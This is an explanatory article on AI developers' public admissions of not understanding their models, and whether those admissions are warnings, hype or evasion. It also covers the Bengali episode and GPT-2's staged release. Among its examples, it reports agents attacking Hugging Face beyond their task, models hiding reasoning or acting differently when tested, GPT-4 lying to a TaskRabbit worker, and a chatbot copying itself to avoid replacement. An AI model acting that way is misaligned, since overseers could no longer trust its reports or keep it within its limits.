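# When AI developers say they do not understand their models: warning, hype or evasion

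## What developers say they do not understand

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often tell the public that they do not fully understand those systems. Chief executives, chief scientists and researchers have said so in posts, interviews and testimony, and in October 2026 one company included a similar statement in its share prospectus. Some listeners take these statements as honest warnings, while others take them as advertising or an excuse made in advance.

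On 1 September 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" (Axios, *AI creators race to understand their creations*). On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that people were finding AI harder and harder to understand and control (The Straits Times, *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*). On 22 November Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer of Meta, wrote of a mathematical proof completed with the help of an "alien mind" that humans do not understand (The Free Press Journal, *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*). Such admissions of ignorance, in which a developer says publicly that it does not know how its model works, what the model can do or how it will behave, began before 2026. Sundar Pichai of Google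 made one in a television interview, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two founders of the AI company Anthropic, made longer ones in an essay and a speech.

Altman, Pachocki and Wang admitted to different gaps in their understanding. Pachocki wrote about the systems themselves. Altman's sentence concerns what capable AI will do to the world, which a person could fail to understand even if they knew everything about the inside of a model. Wang spoke about both. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* includes, besides his remark about the alien mind, his prediction that nearly every field could advance "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". Press coverage can blur the difference. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quoted Altman's sentence, along with other reporting, under a headline about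 a model that "we may never fully understand".

### Models, weights and training

A model, in this context, is a very large mathematical function. A language model, the type behind chatbots, turns a stretch of text into numbers and passes them through a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. The result is a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The model's weights are the billions of numbers used as multipliers, and they determine what the model outputs.

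Training sets a model's weights; developers don't enter them by hand. The weights start out random, and the model's output is gibberish. The developer's computers give the model a piece of text without its continuation, measure how far its prediction falls from the real continuation, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each step replaces a weight w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η is a small number that sets the step size. The computers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. Later stages adjust the weights further, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some test.

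Engineers choose the training text, the model's structure and the rewards, which gives them a good deal of influence over the result, but they do not choose what any single weight does. Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research told Axios that developers are less able to design specific behaviours than the makers of traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it".

A developer that holds a model's weights can rerun any of its calculations exactly and still not understand why it gave a particular answer. If a model tells a patient that two medicines are safe together, the developer can record all of the billions of steps that led to the answer, but no step will be labelled "drug interaction". The record does not show whether the answer depends on something like medical knowledge, the wording of the question, or a resemblance to some unrelated text. Each of these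 influences is spread over a great many weights, and each weight also contributes to answers on many other subjects. Explaining the answer requires translating the arithmetic into terms a person can reason with, which nobody can yet do for most answers from a large model.

A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner workings are hidden, either because nobody understands them or because the owner does not disclose them. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, so it can remedy only the lack of understanding. When the owner is withholding what it knows, the remedy is transparency, which means disclosing things such as training data, instructions to the model and test results.

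### Three kinds of ignorance

A developer who says "we do not understand our models" may mean that it cannot explain why a model gave a particular output, tell which abilities a new model will have, or predict how a model will behave in situations unlike those of its tests. A developer can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists explained how it relieves pain, and in that time they learned a lot about what it does to patients.

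Developers can see the arithmetic behind a single output, and many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which are easier to read and can be informative. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios reported that investigators later read one agent's written reasoning, in which it had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible, that other agents were doing the same, and that it should continue. But there was so much written reasoning that the investigators had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they called "often-unreliable". There is also no guarantee that the written steps match the computation that produced the action. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are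 too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story, a claim outsiders have no means to check.

Interpretability research aims to examine what happens inside a model, beyond the reasoning steps it writes out. In December 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released what Axios called the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. DeepMind compares them to a microscope and wants researchers to use them to look for, among other things, "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". The comparison seems fair, because such tools let a researcher examine some of what goes on inside a model while it works, which was hardly possible a few years ago. The researcher may still be far from a full account of why the model gave one answer and not another.

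An output can also be sound when nobody can say how the model reached it. Wang's remark about the alien mind concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. His essay did not name the proof or who found it, but The Free Press Journal connects it with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, who said on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof with Anthropic's model Claude. His work has since passed several computer-based checks. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing how Claude works. The patient with the two medicines has no comparable check, and the same is true of the user in most uses of AI.

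The abilities of a new model are partly predictable. The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, some of them nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. It reports that more computing power, in training and in use, continues to produce better models overall, as do techniques that developers apply after the initial training. Particular abilities are harder to foresee. Leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but fail at counting the objects in a picture, an unevenness the review calls "jagged". In a passage that Computer Weekly quoted, the report says that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

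Testing a finished model reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. Success at a task shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right way to ask. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. *OpenAI co-founder warns AI models are becoming harder to control* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference in New York that engineers do not always know all the capabilities their models have. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

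Behaviour in new situations is probably the hardest of the three to be sure about, and in one respect it has become harder. Developers usually give a model a task, watch what it does, and assume it will behave much the same in real use. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more commonly distinguish between tests and real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release. According to the review's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models change their behaviour depending on whether they detect a test. The release also reports that certain failures, such as "hallucinations", in which a model presents invented facts as true, have become less common. But reliability on familiar tasks gives little assurance about rare and strange situations, such as the attack on Hugging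 Face, in which agents given a benchmark to solve went after another company's computers.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (how well a model keeps to the goal its developers intended), wrote in early September that auditing for it "is starting to get really hard" and that auditors would need new techniques, perhaps from interpretability. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from the latter, went further in testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October, reported in The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026): "We don't know how to prevent them from developing goals of their own." Coxon's claim is stronger than the one in the international review. It is well documented that models sometimes behave in ways their tests did not reveal, but researchers disagree about the forecast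 that models will form lasting goals against their makers' wishes.

### The four charges

Critics make four complaints about developers who say they do not understand their models. The first is hype, because people may overrate a product when they hear that even its makers cannot understand it. The second is mystification, which means presenting as unknowable what the company knows or could find out. The third is that developers shift blame, since no one seems responsible for the harm caused by a model that no one can explain. The fourth is safety-washing, which means using the language or appearance of safety work to gain trust without reducing risk to match.

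Only the charge of mystification disputes what the developer says. A company could be guilty of the other three while telling the truth, so showing that the model is better understood than the company claims does not prove hype or blame-shifting unless the critic also shows how the claim affected its audience. The charges also don't fit together perfectly. Hype makes the company look like the owner of something formidable, while blame-shifting makes it look helpless. One sentence might impress a customer and make the company look helpless to a court, but it would be rash to assume that it does.

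### Truth, sincerity and effect

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether the statement is true, whether the speaker believes it, and how it affects the people who hear it. Each needs different evidence. The state of research, described above, is the evidence on whether the statement is true. The speaker's conduct is better evidence of sincerity than the speaker's words, though an outsider can rarely be certain. The effect is what buyers, investors, legislators and juries come to think and do, which may not be what the speaker intended.

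Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Critics sometimes wrongly conclude that an admission must be false or cynical because it helps to sell the product, and defenders sometimes wrongly conclude that it cannot be marketing because it is true. Altman's post of 1 September illustrates the problem because it was both a product announcement and an admission. In it, he said that OpenAI had finished training Astra, called the model a "significant step forward", and wrote that "caution is warranted", according to TechRadar.

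The admission is true but weak, since nobody fully understands the consequences of any powerful technology. The international review supports much stronger claims. It is less certain that Altman believes the admission, though OpenAI's conduct at the time was consistent with his believing it. The company had slowed its most advanced training after the Hugging Face attack, and it gave Astra a limited release, citing the model's abilities in cybersecurity. A sceptic can answer that a company with a damaged reputation had other reasons to do both. Still, the simplest reading is that he meant it. According to Mint's *Future AI to have ‘superhuman’ capabilities*, he had earlier told an interviewer that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" and, in the same interview, promised "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

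Two days before Astra's release, Altman told his readers that the model was a large advance and that AI had become so capable that nobody understood its consequences. The second claim makes the first more impressive, whatever he intended, and that is useful to a company about to sell a model. The statement can therefore be true, sincere and good for business at once. It is hard to say how much business it brought, and not every reader came away with a better opinion of Astra. The TechRadar writer took the post as a reason to consider doing without it altogether.

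Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, lists risks to the investment on 93 of its 335 pages. One is that AI, now that it contributes to Anthropic's own research, could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. American companies must disclose such risks before they sell shares to the public. The warning may put some buyers off, but it also protects Anthropic, because investors who have read it will find it harder to complain later that the company hid the danger. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such filings, which weakens the passage as evidence that Anthropic is unusually candid. Anthropic's list is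 still much longer than that of SpaceX, which owns a rival AI developer and used 38 of more than 250 pages.

The prospectus is also a sales document. In their letter to shareholders, the founders both praised the product and warned about it when they wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the document contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he would like AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public.

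## How admitted ignorance can make a product look more powerful

Critics who call these admissions hype argue that when a company says it cannot explain its own system, listeners conclude that the system contains a mind, or some force that has outgrown its makers. Buyers, investors and reporters then, they say, rate the product more highly than its performance justifies.

A car maker that said it did not know why its brakes worked would presumably sell fewer cars. People who hear that nobody understands a chatbot could just as reasonably conclude that its makers have done a poor job as that it is powerful. The critics therefore have to explain why ignorance, which counts against most products, would count in favour of AI, and then show that it does.

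### Enchanted determinism

Campolo and Crawford (2020), in *Enchanted Determinism*, offered an explanation two years before ChatGPT appeared. They studied how researchers and journalists talk about deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks that underlies today's language models. They began with the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that modern people no longer believed in mysterious forces and assumed they could in principle master everything by calculation. Weber called this disenchantment. Deep learning consists of calculation, so it ought to be a perfect example, yet its practitioners keep describing it as magic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called its success "a kind of magic" because nobody could yet say why it worked so well. Ali Rahimi of Google criticized the field by comparing it to alchemy.

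Campolo and Crawford call this way of talking enchanted determinism. It presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, but also as accurate enough to detect a person's identity, emotions or character. The determinism comes from the claimed accuracy, because an institution that trusts the predictions will use them to sort people, for example in health care or the courts.

This partly explains why AI might differ from brakes. Buyers expect brakes to work, and an engineer can tell them how. When a program does something unexpected and its makers can't give an ordinary explanation, the audience is free to imagine an extraordinary one, and the makers' ignorance makes the success look greater. Campolo and Crawford accordingly look for enchanted determinism where systems succeed, at least by their engineers' standards. They also write that it is "not reducible to marketing hype",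 because experts and critics of the technology talk this way too.

One of Campolo and Crawford's cases is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Go experts. Lee said he was speechless, and a Wired reporter wrote of the "rather mysterious talents" of modern AI. The following year Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, compared the successor program, AlphaZero, to an alien playing chess. Campolo and Crawford answer that nothing otherworldly had happened, since the program had found its moves by mathematical optimisation on a scale no human player could match.

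Some of the wonder at AlphaGo was justified, because it won the match. Spectators could be amazed by its 37th move without overrating the program. They would overrate it if they took its skill at Go as a sign of general intelligence, and words like "genius" and "alien" make that mistake easy.

Their other main case is more troubling. In 2018 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that software could tell people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They took pictures from an American dating site, kept only white faces, used a neural network to convert each face into 4,096 scores, and fitted a simple statistical model to the scores. The model was right for 81 per cent of the men and 71 per cent of the women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski found the difference hard to explain. They suggested that faces contain more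 information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and noted that the result was consistent with a disputed theory about prenatal hormones.

Campolo and Crawford object that the researchers offered an accuracy rate instead of an explanation. They point out that such networks often pick up incidental patterns, such as the backgrounds of pictures. People also choose their dating photographs, so the model could have relied partly on grooming or pose. Nobody needs to assume that faces hold a hidden truth only a machine can read, but because the researchers could not say what the model was using, people were free to assume it.

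When developers do not understand how a network works, they cannot fully explain its failures or its successes. Campolo and Crawford describe a network that classified a picture of a panda, with high confidence, as a gibbon after researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see. A developer who mentions this error along with AlphaGo's 37th move gives a fairer account of what nobody understands. Someone who admits ignorance only when discussing successes is closer to advertising, whatever the intention.

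Campolo and Crawford worked from published statements by researchers, companies and journalists. They found that all three use the language of magic, but they did not measure what readers concluded from it.

### The 60 Minutes interview and the Bengali claim

In the spring of 2023 Google was trying to catch up with Microsoft, which had just connected its search engine to the technology behind ChatGPT. Google had released its own chatbot, Bard, in a limited form. On 16 April the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast Scott Pelley's interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Fordyce and Murray (2023), in *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*, saw the interview as part of a publicity campaign by a company that usually avoided the press.

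The order in which viewers heard these claims matters, and Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* records it. The narrator first said that some AI systems were teaching themselves skills that nobody had expected. The example was a Google program that had adapted "on its own" when prompted in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with very little prompting the program "can now translate all of Bengali". Pichai spoke next. He said that people in the field call one aspect of this a black box, where you "don't fully understand" and can't quite tell why the program gave an answer or got one wrong. He added that researchers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving.

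Taken alone, Pichai's remark fairly describes the state of research in 2023, and he applied it to mistakes as well as successes. The broadcast does not include the question he was answering. Because his words followed the story about Bengali, Google's chief executive seemed to be confirming that a machine had learned a language by a process unknown to its makers.

Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team and by then worked at Hugging Face, objected that Google had trained the program on Bengali. BuzzFeed News identified the program as PaLM, the language model underneath Bard, and CBS told The Daily Beast the same. Mitchell cited Google's paper on PaLM, where Bengali makes up 0.026 per cent of the training data. She wrote that a model trained on Bengali will easily switch to Bengali when prompted in it, and that no AI can speak a well-formed language it has never had access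 to.

Bengali made up only 0.026 per cent of PaLM's training text, which *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reports was 780 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) long. If the percentage refers to tokens, PaLM still processed about 200 million tokens of Bengali, roughly the length of a thousand books or more.

Google replied to BuzzFeed News that it had never claimed otherwise. Its spokesman, Jason Post, said the company had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions, and that the model had picked up those abilities on its own. This claim is much smaller than the one on television, and more interesting. Pichai had gone further at Google's developer conference in 2022, where he said that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are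 the same sentence in two languages, which engineers normally use to build translation software.

About a month after the broadcast, Briakou and colleagues, two of the three at Google, published an audit of PaLM's training data. One program found passages that mixed English with any of 44 other languages, including Bengali. A second matched sentences in the two languages that had nearly the same meaning. They found more than 30 million translated pairs, with at least thousands for every language they studied. Google had not put the pairs there on purpose. They were already in the web pages, books and online conversations used to train PaLM. The programs make mistakes, probably more in languages with less text online, but they would have had to fail very badly on Bengali for Pichai's 2022 statement to be right.

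The researchers then measured how much the translated pairs mattered by training smaller models with and without them. In a model with one billion weights, removing the pairs cut the score for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English from 12.5 to 5.1 on BLEU, a 100-point scale of how closely a translation matches a human one. In a model with eight billion weights, the score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models depended less on the pairs, and PaLM has 540 billion weights. So Post may have been right that much of PaLM's skill at translation came from something other than ready-made examples, although nobody removed the pairs from PaLM itself.

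Manyika's "all of Bengali" was also an overstatement. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it an "unscoped, unsubstantiated claim" and asked how anyone had tested it. Briakou and colleagues tested PaLM on about a thousand sentences from Wikipedia in each language. Given five examples, it averaged 35.4 on BLEU when translating into English from the languages with the least training text, which include Bengali, and 40.6 from the four large European languages. That is a good result for a model that nobody had set out to teach translation. When translating from English into the languages with the least training text, with the usual prompt and no examples, it produced text in the right language only 69 per cent of the time.

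CBS's narration was false, since Google had trained PaLM on Bengali. Pichai's claim of the year before was almost certainly false too. It is true, however, that PaLM could translate even though Google's engineers did not set out to teach it to. Researchers have not fully explained this ability, but it is much less strange than a machine learning a language that was absent from its training data.

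The strange version of the story spread. Quartz reported that Manyika had discussed how one of Google's systems "taught itself Bengali, even though it wasn't trained to know the language". When the clip resurfaced, NDTV repeated the story and wrongly attributed Manyika's description of the model to Pichai. But NDTV's wording, that Google had not specifically trained the model for the task, was closer to the truth than the original narration.

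Mitchell thought the error was convenient for Google, writing that belief in magic properties "serves Google's PR goals". In a line quoted by Bjarnason (2023) in *Google CEO peddles #AIhype on CBS 60 minutes*, Bender made the related point that a company that creates ignorance about its training data will of course find its system's performance surprising. Mitchell (2024) later put the relationship between what goes into a model and what comes out first on her list of gaps in the industry's approach, in *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

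The case supports one step in the critics' argument, since an admission of ignorance placed beside an impressive example led professional reporters to describe a product as more capable and more independent than it was. It also suggests that the example influenced them more than the admission did. Had the programme placed Pichai's sentence after one of Bard's blunders, viewers would have heard it as an apology for an unreliable product.

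### What an admission takes for granted

A developer can also create hype more subtly by saying that it does not know how its model reasons, because the audience will then argue about how the model reasons while accepting that it does. For example, 60 Minutes viewers who wondered how a program could have learned Bengali by itself had already accepted that it had done so.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "quite suspect" when promoters of language models describe the source of their systems' capabilities as mysterious. In her view, the capabilities are an extrapolation from scores on limited sets of test questions. The model may only be producing likely sequences of words that its testers interpret as reasoning. Anyone who then asks where the reasoning comes from is asking about something no one has shown to exist.

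Campolo and Crawford accept that the systems often succeed at the tasks their engineers set, and worry about what the success hides, but Bender doubts that the success amounts to the ability the companies name. Her doubt is reasonable when the evidence is a score on a multiple-choice test, which a model can reach in many ways. It is harder to apply to results that outsiders can check for themselves, such as a mathematical proof or a program that runs. Bender could still say that finding proofs is not the same as reasoning, but that argument is about what "reasoning" means, and a buyer who needs proofs would have no reason to feel misled.

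So readers can reasonably ask which ability an admission of ignorance presupposes, and whether anyone has demonstrated that ability independently. A modest version of the claim that PaLM can translate Bengali passes this test, but the claim that it can learn Bengali from nothing does not.

### From a black box to a mind

Critics also say that audiences hear "we do not understand it" as "there may be someone in there". The 60 Minutes programme contains evidence for and against this. When Pelley's team asked Bard why it helps people, it answered "Because it makes me happy", and Pelley remarked that it appeared to be thinking. Manyika rejected that impression, saying "There's nobody there." He explained that Bard sometimes looked as if somebody were behind it because it had learned from books and novels full of human feelings. Hassabis was more careful, noting that philosophers had not settled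 on a definition of consciousness. He thought AI might one day be self-aware, but said he definitely did not think it was in 2023.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis used the mystery to suggest that AI has a mind, and Hassabis even explained some of it away. When Pelley asked how AlphaZero could be creative if it was just a machine, Hassabis answered that it plays tens of millions of games against itself, and so explores parts of chess that people have not thought about. The suggestion of a mind came mostly from the programme. After Pichai's remark about the black box, the narrator wondered whether it was "from that black box" that Bard had drawn a short story that seemed so disarmingly human. Earlier, when Bard recommended five books that did not exist, the narrator had called confident error a "very human trait", so that even the product's mistakes made it look more like a person.

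When Pelley asked why Google had "turned [Bard] loose on society" without fully understanding it, Pichai replied that nobody fully understands how a human mind works either. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reported that Bender called this reply a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because Pelley had asked about a company's decision to release a product, and companies do not release human beings. She thought the comparison invited viewers to imagine Bard as something like a person, whom they must live with and perhaps patiently train.

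Pichai had a defensible point, since people rely on one another every day without knowing any neuroscience. But they have long experience of how people behave, and laws for when someone behaves badly, and neither existed for a chatbot a few weeks old. His remark fails as an answer to Pelley, but it does lead viewers to remember the words "mind" and "not understood" together.

A company that says it is uncertain whether its model is conscious is admitting to a different gap from the one Pichai described. He was referring to why a model gave a particular answer, a gap that interpretability research can narrow. Even a complete account of the computation might not settle whether the system has any experience, since, as Hassabis observed, philosophers do not agree on what to look for. An uncertain answer is therefore easy to defend as honest. It is also commercially attractive, because a product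 that might be conscious sounds more remarkable than ordinary software, and outsiders have no test that could expose an exaggeration.

The critics' best reply is that some views of the mind do give an answer. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, holds that a system can care about its survival only if it has something like a body, which would fall apart if the system did not actively maintain it. Today's language models have nothing of the kind, because what a chatbot says has no effect on whether it continues to exist. The April 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* relies on Di Paolo to conclude that AI systems have no will of their own. But his view is one of several schools of thought, and someone who rejects it can keep the question open in good faith.

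Di Paolo's argument is awkward for anyone selling a mysterious mind, because it implies that customers who thought it through would see a real mind as a reason to buy something else. A machine that really cared about itself would make a poor assistant, since it would save its energy, have moods and interests, and sometimes refuse to work. Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it would probably decline to go to Mars.

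### Frightening stories as advertising

An admission of ignorance can make a product sound frightening as well as impressive, and critics argue that the fear can help sell it. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's claims without question. Critics who do this vouch for a technology's power when they warn that it will upend society. Vice interviewed Vinsel for a podcast that applied the idea to warnings that AI will kill everyone. The presenters said people make that sort of prediction "when they're selling something".

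Quartz's article about Bengali is a small example. It opened with the worry that AI could develop skills against its programmers' wishes, and suggested that the 60 Minutes interview might add to it. The worry seems sincere, and it rested entirely on the claim that PaLM had taught itself Bengali.

Quanta Magazine makes a similar case about system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models to describe tests, limits and risks. Its main example is the Alignment Research Center's test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the story in The New York Times and on The Daily Show, where the studio audience gasped. In his version, GPT-4 could not solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person through the website TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

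The transcripts are less dramatic. They show that the researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person, gave it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown, communicated with the worker on its behalf, and reminded it of its task when it lost track. GPT-4 did invent the vision impairment. The system card left out the prompts and the help, so Harari's version was close to what OpenAI had published.

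The essay's other example concerns Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI. In a lecture in July 2025 he described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when it learned that researchers were going to replace it, and said that it did not want to be shut down. Transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, contain an instruction to the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and an email explaining how it could copy itself. Hinton told the magazine that he had based his remarks on a paragraph in a system card from Anthropic. He also defended their substance, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent system that can set itself intermediate goals will work out that it must survive to reach the goals people give it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (no relation to Margaret Mitchell), answered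 that people do not behave like that, since someone sent for a cup of coffee does not begin by gathering the world's resources.

A company might make its product sound scarier than it is for the publicity. The essay suggests, with a "perhaps", that a story like this is "the best advertising money can't buy". Critics have said much the same about OpenAI's GPT-2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the companies withheld as too dangerous. The essay shows convincingly that the system card lost important context and that famous people then spread the story to very large audiences, but it only guesses at the motive. It also concludes that AI systems would not trick or harm people to avoid shutdown unless someone told them to. Three months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. The attack does not show that the agents wanted to survive, but it does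 show that alarming behaviour can arise without a researcher prompting it, and that some frightening reports simply describe what happened.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, extends the argument from single stories to the whole debate about existential risk, the possibility that AI will destroy humanity. It points to OpenAI's 2015 launch statement, in which the company wrote that "it's hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society", and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. OpenAI was admitting ignorance about the consequences, but both halves of the admission assume that they will be enormous. According to the institute, such hopes and fears both support an image of AI as all-powerful and draw attention away from the flaws in actual systems.

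The institute names two effects. The first is political. If AI is that dangerous, the United States must keep it from China, and the government has tightened export controls accordingly. The second is commercial. The institute says warnings about AI make more people notice it, which is "fueling adoption" and strengthening the companies. The export controls are at least some evidence of the political effect, but the institute offers no survey or sales figures to support the commercial one.

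### Whether anyone rates the product higher

The weakest part of the critics' case is the claim that wonder leads people to rate a product more highly. The critics document in detail what companies and reporters have said, but they infer how buyers and investors responded, usually from the companies' success. Companies with popular products would have prospered anyway.

The recorded reactions are mixed. Pelley, the first person to hear Pichai's admission, responded with a challenge about responsibility, though his programme then went back to marvelling at Bard. The experts who wrote about the broadcast on Twitter were scornful. Altman's post left the TechRadar writer less keen on Astra. The audience that gasped at Harari's story may have gone home more impressed by GPT-4, more frightened of it, or both, but fear would not necessarily make them want the product.

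An admission can also raise a company's standing without making its product look powerful. Fordyce and Murray thought that Pichai was trying to take the high road by talking openly about Bard's flaws. If they were right, he was trying to earn trust and would have wanted viewers to hear the admission as modesty about the product. A company might gain from such an admission even if its audience came to think slightly less of the model's abilities.

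An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would show people the same chatbot with the same sample answers, but one group would read that its makers can explain how it works, another that they do not fully understand it, and a third nothing on the subject. Participants would then estimate how well the chatbot would do on tasks they had not seen, and say how much they trusted the company and what they would pay. If the hype account is right, the admission should push the estimates above the chatbot's real performance. If people take the admission as candour, trust in the company should rise and the estimates should stay the same or fall. The researchers would also have to vary the sample answers, because the Bengali case suggests that an admission has a different effect next to an impressive answer than next to five imaginary books.

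Even a clear result would not satisfy every critic of the industry. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer are hostile to the large technology companies, but they count calling AI doomerism a form of advertising among the approaches that fall "woefully short". They describe officials revoking visas because an AI tool flagged something a person had said. Learning that the tool's makers exaggerated its abilities does not help someone who loses a visa this way.

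## Two models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI in February 2019 and Anthropic in April 2026 each announced a language model but declined to release it in full, saying people could use it to do harm. Critics called both decisions marketing. Other people later tested both models, and their results help show how much of what the companies said was true.

When a company says its model can write convincing fake news or break into computers, it is claiming to know what the model can do, and an outsider with access can check the claim. But no test of the model can refute a company's admission that nobody can foresee what people will do with it. A company can exaggerate the danger by overstating what its model does, or exaggerate its ignorance by understating what it has found out. "Too dangerous to release" sounds like a claim of knowledge even when the company's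 real reason is that it isn't sure.

Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of Anthropic's founders, were among the seven people who wrote OpenAI's post about GPT-2. Sceptics may see this as a repeated publicity method, and admirers as a worry the two have held for seven years.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion weights, and OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could write a continuation that stayed coherent for a page or more. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training text and the training code.

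OpenAI knew a fair amount about what GPT-2 could write. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable. The model did badly on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI disclosed that it had picked the published samples by hand, though it thought them fairly typical.

OpenAI knew much less about how people would use GPT-2, and this was its main reason for withholding the model. It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and spam as possible misuses, and added "other applications we can't yet anticipate". It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI said in a discussion reported by VentureBeat that the company was being cautious because it was not highly confident that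 people would do more good than harm with the model.

Headlines presented the danger with more certainty. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists about the model on condition that they published nothing before an agreed time, which the site considered normal practice. Many articles about an AI too dangerous to release then appeared on the same day. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI had given a few journalists the full model while refusing it to academic researchers, and cited a headline that told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse.

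### The critics and the staged release

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only have withheld it to generate media hype. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher quoted in IEEE Spectrum, thought the most remarkable thing about the affair was how "unremarkable" the technology was.

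Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, made a more practical objection. She argued that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop a malicious group, which could rebuild it from the published paper. OpenAI had acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to gain time for discussion.

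OpenAI then released the model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Stage in 2019 | Weights in the released model | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It was unsure whether withholding the full model was right |
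| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train a model of this ability |
| August | 774 million | It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | It had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

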